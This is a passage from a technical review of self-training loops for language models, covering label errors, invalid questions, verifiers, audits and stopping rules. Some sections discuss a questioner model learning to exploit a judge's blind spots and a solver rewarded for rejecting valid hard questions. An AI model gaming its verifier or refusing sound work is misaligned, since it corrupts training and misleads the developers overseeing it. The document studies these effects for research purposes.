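"Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges" reports experiments with small models, of 14 million parameters, on tasks whose difficulty could be controlled exactly. One model first learned addition, with the digits written in reverse order, from 2 million correct examples with up to 16 digits. In each later round it answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, added its answers to the training data without checking them, and trained again. The model eventually added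 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The same procedure failed on multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze, because the model made more mistakes on the harder problems and then learned from them. Filtering out suspiciously short answers and using majority votes prevented the failure.

A simple invented model shows why one loop can succeed and another fail. Suppose each round's problems are harder, which adds new errors on 1% of them, and k times the previous round's error rate carries over. If k is 0.5, the error rate settles at 2%. If k is 1.2, so that each mistake causes more than one mistake in the next round, the error rate reaches 7% after five rounds and 26% after ten. In both cases, 1% of the labels are wrong in the first round.

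Lee and colleagues' loop had two advantages over R-Zero. It kept the original correct examples in the training data throughout, and it increased difficulty by a small fixed step. However, their models trained directly on every label, whereas in RLVR a wrong label has no effect unless some attempt matches it. This difference offers little protection with pseudo-labels. If the solver's answer matches a wrong label in 30% of attempts, at least one of R-Zero's five training attempts will match it 83% of the time.

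R-Quest provides some evidence that invalid questions do more damage over many rounds than over a few, so a short trial can make a flawed pool look safer than it is. When Li and colleagues removed the feedback on validity, the best score in the first five rounds was only slightly lower (50.27, compared with 51.64), but the solver collapsed in later rounds. Without the feedback on repetition, the late decline was milder and the solver still scored above the untrained model.

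### Which flaw rates the evidence covers

Controlled experiments on label errors in mathematics cover error rates from 10% to 100%, mostly in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They don't test rates of 1% or 5%, which a carefully filtered dataset might reach. The only matched comparison for invalid questions tests a rate of 40%. None of the experiments varies both flaws together, although real pools contain both, so none corresponds directly to the flawed-item rate an audit measures.

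The results also vary too much at any given error rate to support a single threshold. With half the training signal wrong, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when the rewards were reversed, but Qwen3-4B-Base gained more than ten points when the wrong labels were its own mistakes. Llama models deteriorated at error rates that some Qwen models tolerated. The outcome depends on how often the model matches the wrong labels, how much the good problems help with the mislabeled ones, and how many rounds the loop runs, none of which an audit measures by counting flawed problems.

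## Keeping flawed problems out of the training data

A developer whose audit finds many flawed problems can discard them, relabel them with a stronger model, rewrite the bad questions, or change what the questioner is rewarded for. The best choice depends on whether wrong answers or unsolvable questions are more common, because relabeling can't fix a question that has no answer.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 problems contains 560 sound ones, 240 with label errors and 200 invalid questions. A judge model catches 85% of the flawed problems and wrongly flags 25% of the sound ones. A stronger model answers 90% of valid questions correctly.

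| Remedy | Sound problems left | Flawed problems left | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 440 | 44% |
| Discard everything the judge flags | 420 | 66 | 14% |
| Relabel every problem with the stronger model | 720 | 280 | 28% |
| Relabel, and make 170 of the invalid questions valid | 873 | 127 | 13% |

Discarding takes little work but loses 140 sound problems, and judges tend to reject the hard ones most. Relabeling requires an answer from the stronger model for every problem and leaves all 200 invalid questions in place. Rewriting gives the largest clean set, and a solver trained on repaired questions did better than one trained on the invalid originals. But the developer first has to find the invalid questions, and a rewritten question may be easier than the one it replaces.

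These remedies clean an existing pool of problems. In a self-training loop, the questioner will make the same mistakes in the next round unless its reward also changes.

### Checking answers by calculation

#### Differentiating an integral

In VHG, the loop described in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, the questioner writes both a problem and its solution. A verifier then accepts or rejects the pair, and the questioner's reward is

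V · (1 − a)

where V is 1 for an accepted pair and 0 for a rejected one, and a is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. An impossible problem earns nothing, however often the solver fails on it.

For integrals, the verifier is the algebra program SymPy, which differentiates the questioner's antiderivative F and compares the result with the integrand f. This check is much easier than solving the integral. One generated problem asks for the difficult-looking integral of (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x², and SymPy can confirm the answer by differentiating −sin(ln|x|)/x.

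During reinforcement learning, the questioner first learned to write valid pairs, and then harder ones. The share of valid pairs rose from 30.6% at the start to 65.2% after 50 steps and 75.5% after 200. The solver's success rate on valid pairs rose slightly over the first 50 steps, from 36.2% to 42.0%, and then fell to 17.6%.

The solver also improved. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt after rounds one, two and three of each of the two loops. All the models started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

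| Training | Integration contest, final level | Integration contest, qualifier | Textbook and online problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO without self-play | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| R-Zero | 31.9, 30.7, 30.5 | 62.7, 62.8, 62.0 | 51.0, 52.9, 51.0 |
| VHG | 45.4, 49.7, 51.0 | 69.4, 73.2, 74.6 | 64.7, 67.1, 67.8 |

The gap between VHG and R-Zero can't be attributed to the verifier alone, because VHG's questioner also started from textbook material and learned from example problems written by a DeepSeek model, while R-Zero starts with no data. Ordinary GRPO is a more useful comparison. VHG's first-round solver beat it by 4.3 points on average, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.8 that doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

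Differentiating a proposed antiderivative doesn't catch every flaw. The function arctan(tan x) has derivative 1 wherever it is defined, so the check would accept it as an antiderivative of 1. But the function jumps at π/2, so using it to calculate the integral of 1 from 0 to π gives 0 instead of π. The check also doesn't detect repetition. In the first round, a set of 249 valid pairs contained only 102 distinct integrands.

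SymPy can also reject a correct pair, because no program can decide in every case whether two complicated formulas are equal. A new audit should therefore sample the rejected pairs and compare F′ with f numerically at several points. It should also check the accepted pairs for repeats and for answers that hold on only part of the intended range.

#### Running a program

Zhao and colleagues use code execution in a similar way in Absolute Zero. From a program and an input, they create three kinds of task:

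- The solver predicts the program's output, and Python supplies the reference answer.
- The solver finds an input that produces a given output. Python runs the program on the solver's input, so any input that works earns the reward.
- The solver writes a program that fits several examples, and Python tests it on examples the solver hasn't seen.

Before a new program and input enter the pool, Python checks that the program runs, returns something, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output twice. Two runs can miss a program whose output varies. Python can order a set of words differently each time it starts, so a program that returns the first of two words from a set may give the same output twice by chance.

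The third kind of task has a larger gap, because nothing tests whether the proposer's description of the program is right. The proposer adds this description in words because many programs can fit the same few examples. Suppose the program squares its input, but the proposer describes it as doubling, and the solver sees that 0 gives 0 and 2 gives 4. A program that doubles its input fits the description and both examples, but it fails on the hidden example in which 3 gives 9.

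A mathematics problem with a program attached has the same weakness. If the question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 10 are even, and the program loops over `range(1, 10)`, the loop stops at 9 and the program returns 4 instead of 5. The program runs correctly but answers a different question. An auditor of such a pool can spend most of the time comparing the wording of each question with its code, and little time on the outputs.

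A developer can also avoid the translation problem by training on code alone. Training on Absolute Zero's code tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 10.9 points.

### Using a model as the verifier

Most mathematics questions can't be checked exactly. Even when the answer is known in advance, the wording can be faulty. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a method of hiding a value from a problem and asking the solver to recover it. If the hidden value is 3 and the new question is "The square of x is 9. What is x?", −3 is also correct.

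A model therefore examines each new question. It can flag a question whose answer isn't unique or whose text gives away the hidden value. Otherwise it tries to solve the question, and a program compares its answer with the hidden value. Any mismatch leads to rejection, even when the question is sound and the model failed to solve it. Auditors should check how many mismatches come from sound but hard problems.

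VHG's version for general mathematics replaces SymPy with two judge models. DeepSeek V3.2 determines which pairs earn the questioner a reward, and GPT-5.4 checks the problems again before the solver trains on them. After one round, the solver's overall score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, compared with 66.2% for R-Zero's best round and 67.6% for GRPO without self-play. The advantage over GRPO without self-play was about 1.4 points, much smaller than for integrals.

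Using a second judge is sensible because a questioner trained against one model can learn to write flaws that model misses. However, the judge is not blinded, because it reads the questioner's solution while deciding whether the problem is valid. A DeepSeek model also wrote the questioner's initial training examples, and the DeepSeek judge may share some of that model's blind spots.

The judge's instructions also exclude any problem whose intended answer is "no solution". This removes many contradictory questions, but also sound ones that ask for all solutions when there are none. To audit this version of VHG, people should solve samples of both the accepted and the rejected problems without seeing the solutions.

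### Teaching the solver to reject invalid questions

R-Quest uses the solver itself to check whether questions are valid. Before the loop begins, Li and colleagues train the solver on 1,943 questions from R-Zero, of which GPT-5.6-Sol had labeled 802 valid and 1,141 invalid. The solver must answer valid questions normally and write INVALID for flawed ones. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, 0 for a wrong answer, and a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid question.

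The penalty is meant to prevent excessive rejection, but it gives hard problems little protection. Let c be the probability that a question is invalid, as far as the solver can tell, and let s be its chance of answering correctly if the question is valid. Writing INVALID earns c − 0.5(1 − c) on average, and attempting an answer earns s(1 − c). Rejection therefore pays better when

c > (0.5 + s)/(1.5 + s)

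The threshold is 60% for a question the solver would certainly get right and 33% for one it can't solve at all. Since 59% of the training questions were invalid, a solver with no other information would earn more reward by rejecting every question it couldn't solve, despite the instruction in the prompt not to. A penalty of 1.5 would raise the 33% threshold to 60% and remove this incentive in this training set.

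#### How the verdict changes the questioner's reward

During the loop, the solver first gives nine responses to each new question. If more than half are INVALID, the questioner's reward is one half minus the share of INVALID responses. For example, seven INVALID responses out of nine give a reward of −0.28.

If the question passes, the solver answers it ten more times under an ordinary prompt. The questioner's reward is the share of answers that match the most common one or the share that don't, whichever is smaller. To check novelty, a frozen copy of the base model also compares the question with eight others from the same batch, and a single match reduces the reward to zero.

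The nine-response vote also removes questions from the solver's training data. A tenth of that data comes from the original labeled set, so that the solver is still trained to reject flawed questions.

On 297 held-out questions, the solver's balanced accuracy rose from 64.8% before the loop to 72.9% in round ten. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of valid questions accepted and the share of invalid ones rejected. The share of the questioner's raw questions that GPT-5.6-Sol judged valid also rose, from 88.0% in round one to between 94.5% and 97.5% in rounds four to ten.

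#### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues removed parts of R-Quest and recorded each version's best average score over five rounds.

| Version | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |
| Without the novelty check | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| Without the validity check | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
| Without either (R-Zero) | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |
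| With a validity judge that stops learning | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 |

Both checks appear to help, although differences of about a point could be due to chance. Surprisingly, in mathematics, a judge frozen after its initial training (last row) did no better than no validity check at all. The questioner may have learned to exploit the frozen judge's mistakes, but the evidence for this explanation is weak because the frozen judge did score higher in code and general reasoning.

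Filtering can also be too strict. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of novelty comparisons from 8 to 16, the five most common question types in round four fell from 30.0% to 16.8% of the training questions, but the solver's mathematics scores were lower throughout. They suggest that the stricter check suppressed harder variants of familiar problems.

#### The cost in sound questions

On the held-out questions in round ten, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones but also 40.5% of the valid ones. At those rates, if 95% of a batch of 10,000 new questions were valid, the solver would discard about 3,850 valid questions and about 430 invalid ones, raising the valid share to 99%. When most of the pool was invalid, it discarded far fewer valid questions for each invalid one it removed.

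The real loss is probably smaller because the held-out questions came from R-Zero, whereas R-Quest's questioner has learned to write questions that this solver accepts. The loop also takes a vote over nine responses, while the test used only one. But a questioner can learn to avoid valid questions that the solver wrongly rejects, and these would then never appear among the discarded questions. An audit should therefore also use a fixed outside solver to check whether the valid questions are getting easier.

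The high validity figures also need an independent check, because GPT-5.6-Sol labeled the data used to train the solver to recognize invalid questions and later judged the questioner's output. If it misses a certain kind of contradiction, the solver may learn to miss it too, and the measured validity rate will still be high. People, or a judge from another model family, should examine a new sample.

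The labels also need checking, because a validity check alone can't fix wrong labels on valid questions. R-Quest still takes its pseudo-labels from a majority vote, and in round ten nearly half of the majority answers on valid questions were wrong.

### Correcting labels without a stronger model

*Learning What to Practice* describes a stricter filter for DiagEvo that discards questions with close votes, which often produce bad labels. With twelve votes, a six-to-three split between the top two answers passes, but six to four fails. The filter adds almost no computation because it reuses the solver's existing votes. It removes many ambiguous questions, but also hard ones where the right answer only narrowly beats a common mistake.

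AERO instead tries to resolve these disagreements by having the model solve the problem again from each of the two leading answers. It keeps only problems on which the new attempts agree. This adds two responses to the solver's original 16 and requires no outside model.

The corrected labels' lead in accuracy over majority votes was largest in round three, at 20 points. To test the effect on training, Gao and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with majority votes in place of the correction. The overall score on nine benchmarks was 45.7 before training, 46.9 with majority votes and 48.5 with the correction, so the correction accounted for more than half of the 2.8-point gain. In mathematics, the difference between the two methods was only one point.

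Two attempts by the same model can make the same mistake even if they start from different answers. If the model treats every number divisible by both 6 and 10 as divisible by 60, both attempts may arrive at the same wrong count. They can also agree on an answer to a question that has none. In the example of the 200 students whose language classes add up to 220, each attempt would probably give 1/3.

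An audit of AERO's output should therefore estimate label errors and invalid questions separately. It should also include the problems on which the two attempts disagreed. These are likely to be harder than average, and a stronger model could label the valid ones.

### Adding a small amount of human data

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, add human examples to a loop similar to R-Zero's. Their method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The questioner receives zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions.

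The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A small amount of human data helped both models, and with 5% of the collection the larger model slightly outperformed one trained on all of it. But the experiment doesn't show that R-Few's questions were less often flawed, because the solver also trained directly on the human examples, which could explain the gain. Giving the examples only to the questioner would separate any effect of better questions from the effect of direct training.

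Yu and colleagues found that the generated questions stayed about the same length, while R-Zero's became far longer. They tracked length, variety and difficulty, none of which measures validity, since a short, original question can still be contradictory. A new audit should estimate the validity rate and label accuracy of the generated questions alone, because including the human ones would make the pool look cleaner. It should also check for generated questions that closely copy the human examples.

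The work required depends on whether suitable data already exist. WebInstruct was available, but checking a new set of 2,320 problems would take about 1,160 person-hours if two people each spent 15 minutes on every problem.

### Auditing the discard pile

Any filter can make the remaining pool look better by discarding questions that are hard to judge. Suppose a filter keeps 5,000 of 8,000 questions, and auditors find 8 flawed ones in a random sample of 100 that it kept. The flaw rate among the kept questions is probably between 4% and 15%, which may be acceptable. The auditors then check 100 of the 3,000 discarded questions and find that 60 are sound. This suggests the filter discarded about 1,800 sound questions, and probably between roughly 1,500 and 2,070.

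Whether it matters that the filter discards sound questions depends on which ones it discards. The auditors can give the sound questions from the kept and discarded samples to a strong model that wasn't used in the filter. If the model solves 80% of the kept questions but only 40% of the discarded ones, the filter is removing the difficult problems that the developer wanted. Loosening the filter or sending its rejections to a better judge would recover some of them.

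Sound problems that are too hard for the current solver may become useful later. VHG stores verified problems in an archive and retests them each round with the latest solver. A problem can enter the training set once the solver gets it right in at least one of ten attempts, and it leaves when the solver succeeds every time. Developers could similarly store unresolved problems until a stronger judge or a specialist can decide whether they are sound.

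## Deciding when to stop a self-training loop

After each round of a self-training loop, the developer can train again, repair the questions or answers first, or stop and return to a checkpoint (a saved earlier version of the solver). Training for too many rounds can erase all of the solver's gains. In Li and colleagues' ten-round run of R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter solver's mathematics score rose from 46.17 before training to a peak of 49.10 after round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten.

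### When the scores peaked

Other runs also peaked within a few rounds. Huang and colleagues trained R-Zero at three model sizes for four rounds of 15 solver steps each. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* and saw a similar rise and fall in five other self-training methods. *Learning What to Practice* reports seven rounds of DiagEvo.

| Run | Before training | Best score | Last score |
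|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 0.6 billion parameters (Huang and colleagues) | 16.77 | 27.39 in round 1 | 25.15 in round 4 |
| R-Zero, 1.7 billion (Huang and colleagues) | 32.71 | 39.20 in round 2 | 38.27 in round 4 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion (Huang and colleagues) | 42.58 | 49.07 in round 3 | 46.52 in round 4 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion (Li and colleagues) | 46.17 | 49.10 in round 3 | 34.60 in round 10 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion (Wang and colleagues) | Not stated | 42.99 in round 4 | 28.93 in round 15 |
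| DiagEvo, 8 billion | 63.4 | 72.3 in round 5 | 71.4 in round 7 |
| DiagEvo without its record of mistakes, 8 billion | 63.4 | 69.5 in round 3 | 68.0 in round 7 |

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same model, so only the changes within a row are informative. Qwen3-4B-Base starts at 42.58 in one evaluation and 46.17 in another, although both average the same seven benchmarks. R-Zero's best scores in those two papers are almost identical, so its gain is 6.49 points from the lower baseline but only 2.93 from the higher one. Wang and colleagues' 15-round figures count only exact matches on one set of MATH problems, and elsewhere in the same paper R-Zero scores about 79 on MATH.

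In Huang and colleagues' runs, larger models peaked later. This pattern comes from only one run at each of three sizes, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.01 points higher in its second round than in its first. DiagEvo's peak is also shallow, since its score fell by just 0.3 points in round six. All three of its runs had their best validation score in round five, but if rounds five to seven were equally good, three runs would all peak in the same round by chance about one time in nine.

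### Why a bad audit doesn't date the decline

R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter solver was still improving in round three, when 37% of its labels were wrong according to GPT-4o and 51% according to Gemini. The next table shows the label accuracy measured by Gemini and the change in the solver's score for each round.

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% correct, score +10.62 | 69.4%, +6.48 | 71.0%, +5.48 |
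| 2 | 53.4%, −0.24 | 55.2%, +0.01 | 56.2%, +0.38 |
| 3 | 50.8%, −2.10 | 52.2%, −2.17 | 48.8%, +0.63 |
| 4 | 44.0%, +0.10 | 45.2%, +1.24 | 42.2%, −2.55 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that no single level of label accuracy triggers a decline. They say the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the largest did not decline at 48.8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the smallest model made its largest gain with the labels that were 70.6% correct. Its score fell only in later rounds, when about half the labels were correct.

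The conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker. In round three, the two smaller models lost about two points even though their labels were slightly more accurate than those that helped the largest model. In round four, the 1.7-billion-parameter model regained more than a point even though its labels were worse than before. A bad audit result is a reason to expect a decline, but the developer can't predict the round's outcome from it.

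### How much of a change is noise

Several of the changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. In different parts of their paper, Huang and colleagues report scores of 49.07, 49.12 and 49.93 for the 4-billion-parameter solver after round three. These scores differ by up to 0.86 points, which is more than the solver gained in that round.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evaluation results change when the model stays the same. It evaluated Qwen3-8B, with no further training, in the same way as the trained models. The model answered each of 200 MATH problems once per run, with no deliberate randomness. In a second run, it appeared to have lost the ability to solve 9 problems and gained the ability to solve 6. The main cause was the way servers process requests in batches. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed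 verdicts from 16 to 4.

Those flips set a noise floor for a benchmark score. If 16 of 200 verdicts change at random, and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of √16 = 4 problems, or 2 percentage points. An unchanged model's score could therefore move by almost 4 points in either direction. A developer who stopped a loop after a 2-point drop on such a test would often be reacting to noise.

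#### Losses that the average conceals

Average accuracy can also hide damage. To track individual problems, Xu and colleagues had the model attempt each one 128 times at every checkpoint. They counted a problem as solved if at least 59% of the attempts succeeded and as unsolved if fewer than 41% did. Otherwise, it kept its previous status.

One test of this method used 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty. A model trained for three rounds on those of its own solutions that had correct final answers. Its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but it no longer solved 106 problems that it had solved before training. The untrained copy typically lost 8. For more than half of the 106 problems, the success rate fell by more than the untrained copy's rate changed in any of 20 comparisons, so these were not just problems near the cutoff.

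If the model had gained only as many problems as it lost, its average would have looked flat even though it could no longer solve more than a hundred problems it had solved before. However, Xu and colleagues chose problems on which losses would be easy to detect, so 106 in 1,163 is not a normal rate of forgetting. They also used existing problems and had no questioner. To use the method, a developer needs to evaluate the untrained model several times, because a single evaluation gives a poor estimate of the noise.

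One run of a self-training loop is weak evidence about whether its design works. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on solutions that agreed with a majority vote, average accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The R-Zero scores have this limitation, since those at each size come from a single curve.

### Repetition as a rival cause

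Scores may fall because the questions become less varied, not only because more of them are flawed. In the R-Zero run by Li and colleagues, the five largest question types grew from 17% of the solver's training questions in round one to 69% in round five. The share of invalid questions rose over the same rounds, so the timing of the decline can't show whether reduced variety or invalid questions caused it.

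R-Zero's repetition penalty misses much of this because it compares only wording. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the penalty also covers only the current batch, so a questioner can reuse a successful question from an earlier round.

A question's penalty equals its cluster's share of the batch, so splitting similar questions across clusters reduces the penalty. Suppose 22% of the questions in a batch require the same calculation. If the program puts them all in one cluster, each loses 0.22 from a maximum reward of 1. Li and colleagues found 22 clusters for R-Zero's most common question type. If differences in wording spread the questions evenly over that many clusters, each loses only 0.01.

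Experiments that remove one component suggest that both causes matter. When Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero without its repetition penalty, the mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76, almost twice the drop from removing the consistency filter. In R-Quest, however, removing the validity check led to a late collapse, while removing the novelty check caused a milder decline. R-Quest's novelty check is stricter than R-Zero's penalty. Questions of a type that makes up 10% of the batch pass R-Quest's check 43% of the time, and this falls to 6% for a type that makes up 30%. In round five, the five largest types made up 24% of R-Quest's training questions.

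A self-training loop can also make a model worse when it keeps only solutions that reach the correct answer. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) found this in *Better, Faster*, a study of self-training on medical questions with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the retained solutions were to easy questions, and many were repetitive. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the most repetitive correct solutions was less accurate than one trained on correct solutions chosen at random.

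Xu and colleagues saw an even sharper mismatch between the labels and the solver. In one reinforcement learning run on existing problems, the accuracy of the majority-vote labels rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, so an audit of the labels would have shown an improvement. At the same time, the solver collapsed into endless repetition, and the share of its test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

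An audit that finds no wrong answers or unsolvable questions does not show that a self-training loop should continue, because the problems may lack variety. For example, a pool of 3,000 correctly answered versions of the same five problems would have a flaw rate of zero.

#### Measuring what a round adds

Wang and colleagues propose an automatic test for repetition. They train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from the previous round. They then measure how hard that model finds it to predict the new round's text. For each round t, they calculate

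C = (average prediction difficulty of round t) − (average prediction difficulty of round t − 1)

where the difficulty of a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gives each token. A value near zero means that the new text closely resembles the old. Their rule stops the loop when C stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

In the 15-round run of R-Zero, C reached zero in round three, one round before the solver's score peaked. More familiar signals, such as variety of wording and spread of rewards, fluctuated without giving a clear warning. Across six self-training methods, C first fell below the limit one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping by this rule gave an average score of 46.32, within 0.83 points of the best checkpoint, compared with 39.01 without the rule.

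The rule adds about 2% to the computation of a round on an 8-billion-parameter model. But C measures only how new the text is, so it would stay high if a questioner kept inventing new kinds of contradiction. The measure can supplement an audit but can't replace one.

### A sequential test for one pool

An auditor who only has to decide whether a pool is good enough can use a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Instead of fixing the sample size in advance, the auditor checks problems one at a time in random order and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

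Suppose the developer considers a flaw rate of 20% acceptable and 40% unacceptable, and accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. These figures are illustrative, and no experiment has established them as limits for training. The auditor keeps a running ratio R, which is the probability of the results so far if 40% of the pool is flawed, divided by their probability if 20% is. R starts at 1 and changes after every check:

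- A flawed problem multiplies R by 0.40/0.20 = 2.
- A sound problem multiplies R by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

The pool fails, and the loop stops, when R reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19. The pool passes when R falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. R starts at 1 and doubles with each flawed problem, so the pool fails if the first five problems are all flawed (2⁵ = 32), but not after only four (2⁴ = 16). Each sound problem multiplies R by 0.75, so the pool passes if the first eleven are all sound (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.042), but not after only ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

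Most samples contain both flawed and sound problems. After f flawed and s sound problems, R is 2^f × 0.75^s. With six flawed problems and four sound ones, R is 64 × 0.316 = 20.25, so the pool fails at the tenth check if it has not already failed. Each flawed problem raises the number of sound problems needed to pass by about 2.4.

| Flawed problems found | Sound problems needed to pass |
|---|---|
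| 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 |

The test takes about 30 checks on average if the true flaw rate is 20% or 40%, and about 50 if it is near 29%, where the results favor neither rate. A fixed sample with the same error rates would need about 55. If two annotators each spend 15 minutes on a problem, 30 checks take 15 hours of their combined time. The test rejects very bad pools much sooner. GPT-5.6-Sol judged about 72% of R-Zero's fifth-round training questions invalid, and at that rate the test would usually end after about eight checks.

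#### Unresolved problems, imperfect judges and repeated tests

If the auditors can't tell whether some problems are flawed, they can keep two ratios, one counting those problems as flawed and the other counting them as sound. The pool passes only if the first ratio falls to the lower limit, and fails only if the second rises to the upper limit. Pools of hard problems will often remain undecided under this rule, so the auditors should cap the number of checks, perhaps at 100.

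Using a judge model changes both multipliers. The judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of flawed problems and wrongly flags 30.2% of sound ones, would flag 42% of a pool in which 20% of the problems are flawed, and 54% of one in which 40% are. Each flag therefore multiplies R by about 1.28, and each cleared problem multiplies it by 0.79. A pool can fail after 12 straight flags or pass after 13 straight cleared problems, but the average test needs roughly 90 verdicts. These figures hold only if the judge's error rates are right for this pool.

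Repeating the test every round also increases the overall risk of a false stop. If every pool has a flaw rate of exactly 20%, a 5% risk per round gives a 40% chance of at least one false stop in ten rounds. Cutting the risk to 0.5% per round keeps the ten-round total below 5%. A pool then fails only after eight flawed problems in a row, but eleven sound ones in a row are still enough to pass it.

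### How costs move the thresholds

Equal error rates make sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Factories face the same choice when they inspect a shipment. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, recommends a lower risk of accepting bad lots when defects are expensive and of rejecting good lots when rejection is expensive. In a training loop, accepting a bad pool wastes a round, and rejecting a good one can end the loop too early.

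| More costly mistake | Risk of failing a 20% pool | Risk of passing a 40% pool | Flawed in a row to fail | Sound in a row to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5 | 11 |
| Wasting a round | 10% | 1% | 4 | 16 |
| Stopping early | 1% | 10% | 7 | 8 |

The developer can also change the two flaw rates. If 10% is acceptable, 20% is not, and both error risks are 5%, the pool still fails after five flawed problems in a row, but it needs 25 sound ones in a row to pass.

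A wasted round does fairly little harm if the developer saves every checkpoint. In the ten-round run of R-Zero, a developer who kept the solver from round three would have wasted seven rounds of computation. One who kept only the latest solver would also have lost 14.5 points of accuracy. Saved checkpoints don't help a developer who stops too early, because the developer never learns what the next round would have added.

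The value of continuing changes over the run. Let c be the cost of a round and b the benefit of training on an acceptable pool, measured in the same units. If a bad pool brings no benefit, and the developer can undo any damage by going back a checkpoint, training is worthwhile when the probability that the pool is acceptable exceeds

c/b

Suppose a round costs as much as half a benchmark point is worth. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter solver gained 5.48 points in round one, so training would have been worthwhile with only a 9% chance of an acceptable pool. In round three it gained 0.63 points, which would have required a 79% chance. Developers don't know a round's gain in advance, but they can estimate it roughly from the previous round's. A fixed standard is likely to be too strict early in the run and too lenient later.

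Wang and colleagues conclude that stopping slightly late does less harm than stopping too early, but their results support this only for large errors in timing. With their default limit for C, a tenth of its first value, the average mathematics score was 53.55. Halving the limit, which delays the stop, lowered the score to 53.18, and doubling it, which brings the stop forward, lowered it by nearly the same amount, to 53.21. Only tripling the limit did noticeably more harm, lowering the score to 52.46.

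The thresholds of 20% and 40% would sometimes stop a loop that is still working. R-Zero's third-round pool would probably have failed the audit, although the 4-billion-parameter solver gained 0.63 points from it. R-Quest is a stronger example, because its solver performed best in the tenth round, when about 48% of the raw pool was flawed. If the filtered pool was similar, the test would probably have ended the run before then. A failed audit is therefore a better reason to repair the pool than to abandon the loop immediately.

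### A procedure for each round

The audit should come before training. In the 8-billion-parameter loop that Wang and colleagues measured, generating the data took about 18% of a round's computation and updating the model took the rest. Rejecting a pool before training therefore saves most of the round's computation and keeps the solver from training on flawed problems.

1. Before the first round, set aside several hundred validation questions with trusted answers, and score the untrained solver on them several times to measure the noise.
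2. In each round, generate and filter the questions, save the current solver, and wait to train.
3. Run the sequential test on the filtered pool. Record whether each flaw is an invalid question or a label error.
4. Group a random sample of about 200 questions by the task they set, and calculate the share of the five largest groups.
5. Continue, repair or stop according to the table below.
6. After training, score the new solver on the validation questions and compare it with the best checkpoint so far.

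| Audit of the new pool | Recent validation scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, with varied questions | Rising, or level within the noise | Continue |
| Passes, but a few tasks dominate | Rising or level | Repair: remove repeats and strengthen the novelty check |
| Fails or remains undecided | Rising or level | Repair the labels or questions, then audit a new random sample |
| Fails again after repair | Any | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
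| Any | Below the best checkpoint by more than the noise, twice in a row | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |

The type of flaw determines the repair. A new sample is needed because the auditors have already found and fixed the flaws in the old one. No study has tested this whole procedure. Requiring two low scores in a row is a judgment about how much bad luck to tolerate.

#### Detecting a plateau

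A score that never falls but has stopped rising also wastes computation. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, developed a sequential test for this case. It compares each new version of a system with the current one on the same validation questions. Let x be 1 for a question that only the new version gets right, −1 for one that only the current version gets right, and 0 otherwise. The test starts a tally at 1 and multiplies it, for every question, by

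1 + λ(ε − x)

where ε is the smallest average gain worth having and λ controls how fast the tally responds. A new tally begins each round, and the loop stops when any tally reaches 20. With ε = 0.01, λ = 0.4 and 200 questions, a round that changes no answers multiplies the tally by 1.004²⁰⁰, or about 2.2. Four such rounds in a row bring it to 24 and stop the loop. If every round were still expected to improve the system by at least ε, a false alarm would take 20 rounds or more on average.

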